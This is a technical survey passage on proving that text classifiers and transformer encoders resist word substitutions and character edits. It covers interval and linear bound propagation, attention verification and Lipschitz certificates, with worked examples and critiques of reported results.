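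A linear layer multiplies the width of each input range by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. In the toy review, A has width 0.9 and B has width 0.5, so the lead has width 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3. Narrowing the boxes therefore narrows the final range. Moving "fine" from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.3) would raise the worst-case lead from 0.1 to 0.5.

Doing this to every synonym is risky because chains of near-synonyms can link words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that merging all linked words would put 19,122 of their 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang and colleagues therefore train the vectors to reduce each word's largest distance to any synonym in each coordinate, and to push randomly chosen other words away until they are a set distance from it.

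They tested the method on IMDB, Yelp reviews and SST-2, a version of SST, using Jia and colleagues' substitutions. All the figures in the table are proved accuracies for a convolutional network.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the bound | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| Constrained word vectors, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| Constrained word vectors and against the bound | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

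The combination adds five to eight points on every dataset. Constraining the vectors is surprisingly effective by itself, but only if the ordinary training that follows is very short. Wang and colleagues stopped this training after one pass through the data because longer training lowered the proved accuracy.

They also attacked the networks. On Yelp, the best one was 93.40% accurate under attack, 0.3 points below its proved accuracy. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than proved accuracy on the same texts, but the attack used a random sample of 1,000 texts, and the difference is well within sampling error.

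In another experiment, they trained on only some of each word's synonyms and evaluated on the full lists. Proved accuracy fell quickly for networks trained only against the bound, but much less for those with constrained vectors. This suggests that a developer using constrained vectors could add words to a list later without losing most of the certificates. Each new certificate would still need the full list and would not cover substitutes outside it.

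### Bounds on second derivatives

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports 90.7% accuracy under attack on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics. The paper labels this figure "certified robust accuracy", but its results include no proved accuracies.

The method does involve bounds. For a network output F and word-vector coordinates xⱼ, it computes a number Mⱼ that the slope of F along xⱼ never exceeds in size, and a number Tⱼₖ that does the same for the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. Training penalises both. If a swap changes the coordinates by amounts δⱼ, Bouri and colleagues prove that the output changes by at most

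Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The first sum is a valid bound on its own, because Mⱼ limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, so adding the second sum can only loosen it. For example, let F(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, so that M = 2 and T = 2. Moving x from 0 to 0.5 changes F by 0.25. The first sum gives a bound of 1, and both together give 1.25. Second derivatives would help if the formula replaced M with the actual slope at the starting point, which is zero here. The bound would then be exactly 0.25. Penalising curvature may still make a network more robust, even though the second sum doesn't strengthen the certificate.

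The LSTM results have a further gap because Bouri and colleagues compute the bounds only for the last step in each reading direction. A word swap earlier in the text changes the state that reaches this step, and a certificate would need to bound that change too.

The reported accuracies come from three attacks on 1,000 texts per dataset. The attacks take substitutes from WordNet, from adjusted word vectors and from HowNet (a database of word meanings), while the paper defines its perturbation set by near neighbours in a different table of word vectors. Surviving these attacks is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the network is correct on every text in the perturbation set.

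The 90.7% also counts only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, so it was correct under attack on about 57% of all questions. The strongest earlier method in the comparison scored 67.3% under the same attack and 72.8% on unaltered questions. If its 67.3% also counts only questions it classified correctly before the attack, it was correct under attack on about 49% of all questions, which is lower than S-GBT's 57%.

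But the 67.3% may cover all questions. Every earlier method in the comparison is less accurate under attack than on unaltered text, as it must be if both figures count all texts, but S-GBT is more accurate under attack in most cases. On that reading, S-GBT does worse than the earlier method against every attack, on both datasets and with both types of network.

That earlier method comes from Bouri and Saoud's *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which reports 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB. The 2026 comparison lists the same percentage for the method's LSTM under one of the attacks, so the 84.3% is probably not a proved accuracy either. Of the results here that are clearly proofs, those of Wang and colleagues are the strongest.

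### What the developer gives up and what remains trusted

None of these certificates covers a frozen sentence encoder. The certified models often start with pretrained word vectors, but they learn the layers that combine words from scratch, on datasets such as IMDB, which has 25,000 training reviews. The R-U-A-Robot dataset is much smaller and might not be enough for a model to learn what a pretrained encoder has learned about paraphrases.

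Interval bounds are hard to apply to pretrained transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT and got no usable result, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. Wang and colleagues list BERT as a limitation of their own method and attribute this to loose bounds in the attention layers.

Text preparation is simpler here than with a transformer's tokeniser, but it is still part of the trusted base. Jia and colleagues removed words missing from the table of vectors they used to choose synonyms. Wang and colleagues kept a larger vocabulary because some short Yelp reviews would otherwise have had no words left. If a user misspells the only critical word in a review and the program drops it, the certificate covers only the remaining words and their synonyms, which may not mean the same as the original review.

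The synonym list requires more trust, because the proof assumes that every permitted swap keeps the correct label. One swap in Huang and colleagues' work changes the description of a film from "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution", which is awkward but still negative. For a chatbot, a list that allowed "man" as a substitute for "person" could turn "Am I speaking with a person?" into a question about gender. Jia and colleagues cite earlier human judgements that such substitutions usually preserve the label. Those judges saw examples produced by an attack, and they could have read only a tiny fraction of a set of 10³¹ variants. Small changes in meaning might also add up when a variant contains many swaps.

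The guarantee also covers only a narrow range of rewordings. A text must keep the same number of words in the same order, so a certificate for "Are you a robot?" cannot cover "Am I speaking with a person?". A head-only box might contain the embeddings of both. But a word-substitution certificate covers every text its synonym list allows, so anyone can tell from the list which texts are certified. Casadio and colleagues had to generate and embed new sentences to estimate how many landed in their boxes.

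These certificates can also be useful on a live service. At 5 seconds per 1,000 reviews, the verifier could check each incoming message and report whether any permitted swap would change its class. Running the classifier on the message alone wouldn't show this. The check doesn't fully protect against a message that an attacker has already altered, because near-neighbour lists can be one-way. For example, "fine" can be on the list for "great" while "great" is missing from the list for "fine". If an attacker changed "great" to "fine", the certificate for the altered message wouldn't cover the original.

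## Bound propagation through a transformer encoder

Interval bounds are too loose for a pretrained transformer such as BERT. Since 2020, researchers have worked out tighter bounds for transformers, and by 2026 they were verifying text classifiers with six layers, the same number as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. But the proofs for these classifiers cover changes to only one word's vector, within a limited distance.

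### One attention score by hand

Self-attention computes three vectors for each piece of text, called its query, key and value. The network computes piece A's attention score for piece B by multiplying A's query by B's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. Softmax turns A's scores into proportions that sum to 1, and A's new vector is the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions.

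Suppose a query and a key have one coordinate each, and both depend on a change to the text, which we can describe by a number t between −1 and 1:

q = 1 + 0.2t, k = 1 − 0.2t.

The score is qk = 1 − 0.04t², so it always lies between 0.96 and 1. An interval calculation uses only the ranges of q and k, each 0.8 to 1.2, and therefore bounds the score between 0.64 and 1.44. This range is twenty times as wide as the true one because the calculation doesn't account for k falling as q rises.

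Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, keep part of this connection by bounding each product with planes. If q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k, then

l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k ≤ qk ≤ u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k.

The upper bound holds because it exceeds qk by (u_k − k)(q − l_q), and neither factor can be negative. In the example, the planes are 0.8q + 0.8k − 0.64 and 1.2q + 0.8k − 0.96. Substituting the formulas for q and k gives 0.96 and 1.04 + 0.08t, so the score lies between 0.96 and 1.12. The lower limit is now exact, and the range is only four times as wide as the true one.

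Softmax causes a different kind of loss because each piece's proportion depends on every piece's score. Suppose there is one other piece, with a score of 0. The first piece's true proportion lies between 0.723 and 0.731, but the interval bounds on its score allow anything from 0.655 to 0.809. If both pieces have a value of 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 whatever the scores are, because the proportions sum to 1. A verifier that bounds the two proportions separately loses this constraint and puts the average between 0.846 and 1.154.

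Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which is a linear step, and then divides by their standard deviation, which depends on every coordinate. If the numerator lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation between 0.5 and 1.5, the result could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2. Shi and colleagues left this division out of their networks, which made the bounds tighter and hardly affected accuracy. Removing it from a frozen encoder would change the encoder's embeddings.

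### Linear bounds for small text classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and SST sentences. For each word in a text, they looked for the certified radius, which is the largest distance the word's vector could move in any direction without changing the class.

Shi and colleagues' method passes linear bounds through the network much as α,β-CROWN does for a classifier head. The tightest version works backwards from the output, but in an attention layer every position depends on every other, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the text's length. Their method instead passes the bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. On a reduced network, this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 for the fully backward version, and gave almost the same radii.

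The table shows average radii, in Euclidean distance, for ten Yelp test examples. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the class when it replaces the original word.

| Layers | Accuracy | Radius, interval bounds | Radius, linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
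| 3 | 91.6% | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius that interval bounds can certify by a factor of hundreds or more, which helps explain why they failed on BERT. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much more slowly, but at three layers it still covers only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, though the figure for SST is 29%. Some of the gap between the certified radius and that distance may reflect real vulnerability, since a vector between two words can fool the network even if no word does.

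Shi and colleagues ranked the words in each text by radius and found that those with the smallest radii usually carried the sentiment, such as "terrible" and "perfect". On SST, ranking by radius identified the important words better than ranking by the slope of the output.

Single-word radii are hard to justify as guarantees about text, however, because running the classifier on every possible replacement already shows what happens when any one word changes. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest harmful word. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and the 1,000 texts a second assumed earlier, checking one position takes 30 seconds. The result covers every word, including those far outside the certified radius.

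Proofs are more useful when several words can change together, because checking every pair of replacements at two positions would mean testing 900 million texts, which would take more than ten days. Shi and colleagues also certified changes at two positions, but the average radius for the three-layer Yelp network fell to 0.035, about half the radius for one position.

### Tracking shared causes and choosing better planes

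Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, presented DeepT, a verifier that describes sets of vectors as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. The formulas for q and k above have this form, with t as the unknown. Adding them gives exactly 2, because the multiples of t cancel. Multiplying them produces a term in t², which a zonotope cannot contain, so the verifier must replace it with a new unknown. If the verifier uses the fact that t² is never negative, it gets the exact range of 0.96 to 1. If it treats t² as the product of two unrelated unknowns, the range is 0.96 to 1.04.

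In an ordinary zonotope, each unknown varies separately between −1 and 1. DeepT's version can also limit the total size of several unknowns, which suits a ball around a word vector better than a box does. Every product adds unknowns, so DeepT has to merge some to stay fast. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), DeepT also uses the fact that softmax proportions sum to 1.

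Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's certified radii are 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is much more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward method but doesn't verify more. The two papers may be comparing DeepT with different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, since the backward version is slower and generally tighter.

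DeepT's synonym results matter more for text. Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers on long texts in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They report a high success rate on texts where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. These are end-to-end certificates of the same kind that Jia and colleagues produced for smaller networks.

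In 2026, two groups improved the planes that Shi and colleagues had used. Every product has a second upper plane that fits equally well on average, and any mixture of the two is also a valid bound. In the example, the second plane becomes 1.04 − 0.08t. Each plane alone allows a score of 1.12, but their average is 1.04 for every t. Huang, Wei and colleagues note that the plane with the smallest average error may not give the best proof, because the proof depends on the error at the worst input. They therefore adjust the mixtures for each text to raise the worst-case margin between the classes, and report verifying 85% of the cases that existing methods could not verify.

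Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by a different method. They tested networks with up to six layers on SST and Yelp, plus TinyBERT, a four-layer model distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger BERT. Each of the 1,400 tasks lets one word's vector change, with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates.

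| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Time, Shi and colleagues' method | Time, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | SST | 82.6% | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | SST | 82.3% | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | SST | 83.1% | 11.4 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | SST | 80.9% | 4.3 s | 281 s |
| 6 layers | Yelp | 91.4% | 8.1 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT | Yelp | 91.5% | 2.3 s | 175 s |

Mixing the planes made the certified radius up to 3.6 times larger on six-layer networks and up to 2.7 times larger on TinyBERT. A simpler version, which picks one of the two planes for each product by a fixed rule, improves the radius by up to 1.8 times. Its average time for one search for the largest radius is only 10% to 70% longer than the older method's.

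Finding a radius for one word in a six-layer SST network takes about 16 minutes, while trying all 30,000 replacements for that word would take about half a minute. Liu and colleagues consider the method's running times acceptable, which is reasonable for research.

### Exact answers for softmax and for a single attention head

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of the problem exactly. They find the lowest weighted average that softmax can produce, given a range for each score and a fixed value for each piece. At this minimum, every score is at one end of its range. Low-value pieces have their highest scores and high-value pieces have their lowest, so the verifier only has to sort the pieces by value and find where the scores switch from highest to lowest.

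Suppose three pieces have values of 1, 2 and 5, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Of the eight combinations of endpoints, only the four in which the scores switch from 1 to 0 as the values increase, including those where all the scores are equal, need checking. They give averages of 2.67, 2.06, 2.04 and 2.67, so the exact minimum is 2.04. Bounding each proportion separately and adding the results would give a looser lower bound of 1.24.

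The experiments are on small image classifiers, not on text. For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For all ten digits, with a smaller allowed change of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In selected tests on small attention models, the method took under 0.1 seconds per case, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for an optimised version of linear bound propagation.

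In synthetic tests, the new method also certified fewer cases as the number of pieces grew, from 18% with four pieces to 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it knows only the range of each score, so any improvement has to use the connections between scores.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies queries by keys, rather than because of softmax. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case for one attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) can be computed quickly. If the query can vary and the pieces lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two pieces, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

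The fixed-query case is easy because of how the average is built. Let sⱼ be the score of piece j and hⱼ its value in the direction of interest. The head's output can reach a number λ only if some permitted choice of words makes

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.

Each term depends on just one word, so the verifier can choose the worst option at each position separately and then search for the largest λ that works. If words come from synonym lists, it repeats this for each possible query word. For a 32-word text with nine options per word, it evaluates about 2,500 terms for each λ, although the text has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible versions. This works directly only in the first layer, because later layers' input vectors depend on the whole text and no longer come from short, independent lists.

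The two explanations don't conflict, because Ataei's result concerns the hardest possible cases, while Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured how much accuracy existing verifiers lose. On a three-layer SST network, Liu and colleagues found that a better softmax bound raised the guaranteed margin by 1.2% on average, better planes raised it by 0.5%, and using both raised it by 1.6%.

Ataei also provides a bound for when the queries vary, with an error that shrinks with the square of the perturbation. Halving the perturbation roughly halves the real change in the output but reduces the error to about a quarter. The method was tighter than linear bound propagation on every attention head in GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. GPT-2 small is a realistic test network, a pretrained language model with twelve layers. But the results cover one head at a time, with perturbations applied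 to the vectors the head reads, and don't show how the errors combine across the network.

### How close the verified networks are to a sentence encoder

The table compares the sizes of networks that researchers have verified from word vectors to class with the sizes of the encoders discussed earlier. The counts for individual layers are estimates based on the layers' dimensions, and they exclude the table of word vectors, which a verifier only has to look up. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the estimate assumes that the feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the vectors, as is usual.

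| Network | Layers | Weights | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' largest | 3 | 1.6 million in the layers | Whole network, one or two word vectors vary |
| TinyBERT, tested by Liu and colleagues | 4 | 4.6 million in the layers | Whole network, one word vector varies |
| Liu and colleagues' largest | 6 | 9.4 million in the layers | Whole network, one word vector varies |
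| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 6 | 10.6 million in the layers, 22 million in total | Head only |
| BERT, base version | 12 | 85 million in the layers, 110 million in total | No usable result from interval bounds |
| s-gpt 2.7B | – | 2.7 billion in total | Head only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 8 billion in total | Head only |

The smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used is now only slightly larger than the largest text network with a published radius, so its size is no longer a good reason to leave it out of the proof. The encoders with billions of weights are still too large to include.

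None of the work described here verifies a BERT-size model or a sentence encoder from input to embedding. TinyBERT comes closest, but it is less accurate on SST than a one-layer network, so it doesn't show that a verifiable model can keep the benefits of pretraining. Liu and colleagues' other networks also leave out the division in layer normalisation. Huang, Wei and colleagues say that exact methods cannot yet handle transformers as large as BERT.

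### The region a sentence encoder would produce

For a sentence classifier, the verifier would start with the set of permitted vectors at each position, such as the boxes drawn from a synonym list. It would pass bounds through all six layers and then through the steps that produce the embedding. Averaging the vectors and reducing the result to 30 numbers are linear steps, but rescaling the average to length 1 involves another division by an uncertain quantity.

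The result would be a region that, unlike Casadio and colleagues' boxes, is guaranteed by construction to contain the embedding of every permitted text. The head verifier could then take this region as input.

However, the region would have to be very small, because even the trained chatbot heads failed verification on most cubes that extended 0.05 to either side of an embedding. If synonym swaps moved the embedding by 0.01 and the bounds were ten times too loose, the region would extend 0.1 to either side and most proofs would probably fail. The sentiment classifiers are easier in this respect because the verifier only has to show that one score stays above another.

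The developer can avoid some of this loss by passing the encoder's formulas straight into the head instead of first drawing a box around the embeddings. Suppose that, for the toy head from the worked example, the analysis shows that the embedding is (0.5 + 0.1t, 0.4 − 0.2t) for some t between −1 and 1. The smallest box around these points is [0.4, 0.6] × [0.2, 0.6], and the lowest score in it is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, so the proof narrowly fails. With the formulas, the score is 2(0.5 + 0.1t) + (0.4 − 0.2t) − 1 = 0.4 for every t, so the proof succeeds. Analyzing the encoder and head together is therefore likely to prove more than analyzing them separately. A separate region is still useful if several heads share the encoder, because the part of the analysis that takes the most computation only has to run once.

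### Making the encoder easier to verify

Using fewer layers helps most and barely reduces accuracy on sentiment classification. Shi and colleagues' one-layer networks were within a point of the three-layer ones in accuracy, and their certified radius on Yelp was nearly seven times larger. A sentence encoder would probably lose more accuracy with fewer layers. A single word like "terrible" often determines the sentiment of a review, but an encoder has to represent "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as nearly the same question.

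Distillation could produce a shallower encoder that imitates the original's embeddings. The imitation would be imperfect, so the developer would have to retrain the head and measure its accuracy again. This extra work seems worthwhile if the shallower encoder is good enough to replace the original, but the developer would lose the convenience of using a popular encoder unchanged.

Developers could also train an encoder to have tight bounds. Jia and colleagues did this for convolutional networks, which lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews by eight percentage points. This might be harder for a sentence encoder, which needs far more training data and has to be useful for tasks its developers haven't seen. Developers could instead change only the operations that are hard to bound. Liao and colleagues study transformers that use sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring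 pieces a proportion of exactly zero. Sparsemax makes exact verification possible, although Liu and colleagues consider exact verification less scalable than bound propagation. Switching to sparsemax would also require retraining, since a frozen encoder learned its weights with softmax.

Branch and bound leaves the encoder unchanged but takes longer to run. In the attention example, splitting the range of t at zero and using the better upper plane on each side gives the exact range of 0.96 to 1. But for a 32-piece sentence, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 computes about 4.7 million products between quantities that may both vary, while the head has 128 neurons. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds per case even on small image models. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as supporting this kind of search for transformers, so a developer could try it on a small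 encoder without writing a new verifier.

Restricting the perturbation set tightens the bounds without changing the encoder's accuracy, but the certificate then covers fewer perturbations. If the developer can run the classifier on every input in the set, bounds are unnecessary. DeepT's results on synonyms suggest that, for sentiment classifiers, some sets are too large to test exhaustively but still allow tight bounds. Testing the same kind of perturbation on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would show whether this is also true of a sentence encoder.

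### From words to vectors

Certifying a ball around a word vector doesn't show which words the ball contains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain few meaningful words, and suggest using their verifier with the boxes that Casadio and colleagues draw around real variants. But those boxes contain sentence embeddings, which are the encoder's outputs, and the verifier needs sets of input vectors. The developer would have to draw new boxes around the vectors of permitted words, as Jia and colleagues do.

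A developer can easily check whether a certificate covers a single-word replacement. The first layer receives vectors from a fixed table, so the developer can measure the distance from "robot" to "chatbot" and compare it with the certified radius. If the distance is greater than the radius, the certificate doesn't apply to that replacement, and if no other word is within the radius, the certificate covers only the original text. Starting with boxes that contain all the permitted words avoids this problem, but these boxes are larger and may make the proof fail.

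The method is much less suited to other edits. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that balls around word vectors represent word substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps. Even some substitutions don't fit, because the tokeniser may represent the original word as one piece and its replacement as two. A typo such as "robt" can also add a piece, which shifts every later piece by one position. The verifier would then need a separate analysis for each possible number of pieces, and a message with several typos could have many arrangements of pieces even at the same length.

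## Lipschitz certificates for character edits

Bound propagation is hard to apply to typos because each change in the number of tokens needs a separate analysis. A Lipschitz certificate avoids this by bounding how far one edit can move the network's output, whatever the length of the text.

### From edits to embeddings

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Are you a robot?" is one edit away from "Are you a robt?" and also from "Are you a root?". An encoder has Lipschitz constant L with respect to this distance if, for all texts s and t,

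distance between E(s) and E(t) ≤ L × (number of edits between s and t).

Suppose t is k edits away from s. Each edit moves the embedding by at most L, so E(t) lies within kL of E(s). If the head gives the same class everywhere within distance r of E(s), then t keeps that class whenever kL ≤ r. The certificate therefore covers every text within ⌊r/L⌋ edits of s. The radius r could be the ε of a verified ε-cube from Casadio and colleagues' study.

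In the worked example, "Aren't you a chatbot?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.9. If neither coordinate moves by more than d, the score falls by at most 3d, so it stays positive for any d below 0.3. If each edit provably moves each coordinate by at most 0.12, the certificate covers two edits, because 0.3/0.12 = 2.5.

If the proved limit is 0.1 instead, 0.3/0.1 is exactly 3, but the certificate covers only two edits. Three edits could move the embedding to (0.5, 0), where the score is zero and the head outputs "asks something else". The head's output here is constant only at distances below r, so k must be strictly less than r/L. Rounding r/L down is correct when the output is also constant at distance r.

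### How LipsLev computes the constant

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presented LipsLev, a method for small convolutional classifiers that read individual characters. Each classifier maps every character to a vector and slides a window of five or ten characters along the text. At each position, it computes weighted sums of the vectors in the window and applies ReLU. It then sums the results over all positions and computes a score for each class.

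Deleting a character shortens the sequence of vectors, so the method needs a distance between sequences of different lengths. It uses the ERP distance, which aligns the two sequences in order and allows gaps. Each aligned pair adds the distance between its two vectors, and each vector opposite a gap adds its own length. The ERP distance is the smallest possible total. For "robot" and "robt", the best alignment puts the second "o" opposite a gap, so the distance is at most the length of the vector for "o".

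Each layer then gets its own constant:

- For the character table, it is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
- For the convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices, one for each place in the window. (A matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector.)
- ReLU and the final sum have a constant of 1.
- For the class scores, it is the size of the difference between two classes' weights.

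The product of these constants, G, limits how much one edit can change the lead of one class over another. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that multiplying layer constants usually gives a number much larger than the network's true constant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. One run of the network then gives both the class and the certificate, which follows from the size of the lead. For example, a lead of 2.5 guarantees that the class will stay the same under at least two edits.

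Abad Rocamora and colleagues round lead/G down in their paper, which overstates the certificate by one edit when lead/G is a whole number. Their conference slides give the correct condition, that the lead must be greater than kG to certify k edits.

### Results at one and two edits

The table gives results for AG-News (news articles in four topics), SST-2, IMDB and a dataset of real and fake news. For each dataset, it shows the network version with the highest LipsLev result at one edit. Enumeration is exact because it runs the network on every text one edit away. All figures are percentages of test texts.

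| Dataset | Accuracy, unaltered | One edit, enumeration | One edit, interval bounds | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 59.77 |

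The Fake-News results cover only 50 articles, because enumeration took about 16 minutes per article, compared with 0.014 seconds for LipsLev. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own timings, LipsLev is 900 to 138,000 times faster than enumeration. That is three to five orders of magnitude, although they describe it as four to seven orders faster than the alternatives. The interval method has to run most of the network on every edited text, so it is no faster than enumeration, and it proves less.

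These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. In a separate test on SST-2, networks of the same design reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but none of their predictions could be certified. Penalising a large G instead of fixing it at 1 did not help. With the strongest penalty, one network's proved accuracy rose to 55.7%, which a classifier would also score by giving every sentence the same answer. Adding layers lowered both ordinary and proved accuracy.

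### A gap in the proof for insertions and deletions

The formula for G is wrong for some insertions and deletions. The ERP distance counts only the inserted vector, but an insertion also gives the surrounding characters new neighbours, which can change the convolution's output at those characters.

The problem appears in a small network that assigns 1 to "a" and 0 to "b" and uses a nine-character window to subtract the last number from the first. In "abababababababab", letters eight places apart match, so every window entirely inside the text outputs zero. Inserting a "b" in the middle shifts the second half by one place. Four windows now compare an "a" with a "b" and output 1 each, while the windows that overlap the ends of the text contribute the same total as before. The final sum therefore rises by 4, but the formula allows a change of only (1 + 1) × 1 = 2.

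Replacements don't cause this problem in a single-layer network, because every other character keeps its place. For insertions and deletions with a ten-character window, comparing the windows before and after the edit shows that 6G is always enough. A text that LipsLev certifies for six edits therefore still has a valid certificate for one. In a larger test on 1,000 Fake-News articles, LipsLev certifies 15.8% for six edits, compared with the 88.9% that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report for one edit.

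The remaining certificates may still be true. On every dataset, enumeration at one edit found at least as many robust texts as LipsLev certified, so the published shares may well be right for these networks. At two edits, enumeration was too slow to run, and the only check is that the attack results are consistent with the certificates.

### Why a frozen encoder is harder

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rescales every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings are never more than 2 apart. L = 2 is therefore a valid constant for this encoder, but it is useless, because the head would have to give the same class to every embedding. A useful L has to be far smaller. The trained chatbot heads passed verification on most cubes only at the smaller size, ε = 0.005, so certifying most questions against a single typo would need an L of roughly 0.005 in each coordinate.

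The tokeniser is the first obstacle. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges neighbours according to a ranked list of rules. If the only rule merges two "a"s, "aaaaaa" becomes three "aa" pieces. Adding an "a" at the front moves every piece boundary among the original letters, but the list of pieces only gains an "a" at the end.

One edit can change many more pieces under other lists of rules. Nidhögg (2026) proves in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, an independent preprint, that one edit can change at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 pieces if the list has m rules and puts the rules that build a piece before those that use it. GPT-2's list meets this condition, but it has about 50,000 rules, so the limit is about 1.25 billion pieces. Nidhögg also shows that the worst case over all such lists grows with the square of m.

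In real text, a character edit usually changes far fewer pieces than in the worst case. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that with SentencePiece, a common tokeniser, putting different prefixes before a test sentence did not change the sentence's own pieces. Many tokenisers also split the text at spaces first, which confines the effect of most typos to one word. Nidhögg's analysis leaves out this step. But BERT-type encoders add a different vector at each position, so one extra piece changes the encoder's input for the rest of the text. The ERP distance ignores positions, so it would need changes to be suitable here.

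Self-attention is the other obstacle. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. Suppose three pieces have the one-coordinate vectors R, −R and 0, and each piece's query, key and value equal its vector. The third piece gives equal weight to all three, so its output is zero. Moving its vector slightly away from zero shifts the weight towards R or −R, and the output changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the vector. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

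The encoder looks up its input vectors in a finite table, so text never produces arbitrarily large ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the restriction to bounded inputs as harmless in practice. A finite Lipschitz constant exists, but according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Multiplying these bounds over six layers could easily give a number far above 2.

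A good encoder may also need a large L. Changing one character turns "It is now safe to take these tablets" into "It is not safe to take these tablets", and an encoder that represents meaning should move the embedding far in response. A single L for all texts has to be large enough for this edit, even when the user asks about a harmless typo in another text. A local L, which covers only texts near one sentence, could be much smaller.

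A developer can test whether a certificate is possible before trying to prove one. With an alphabet of 60 characters, "Are you a robot?" has 1,964 texts one edit away. Embedding them takes about two seconds at the 1,000 texts a second assumed earlier, and the largest distance an embedding moves is a lower limit on L. Running the head on the same embeddings also shows exactly whether any single edit changes the prediction. Two edits give roughly two million texts, which take half an hour to check. Three give more than a billion, which would take about two weeks, so for a short question a Lipschitz bound becomes useful only at three edits or more. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion, which is another way to get edit-distance certificates.

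### Transformers with limited sensitivity

Researchers have also tried to build transformers with small Lipschitz constants from the start. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) trained a language model with 145 million weights and a proved bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is valid but too large to certify any edits.

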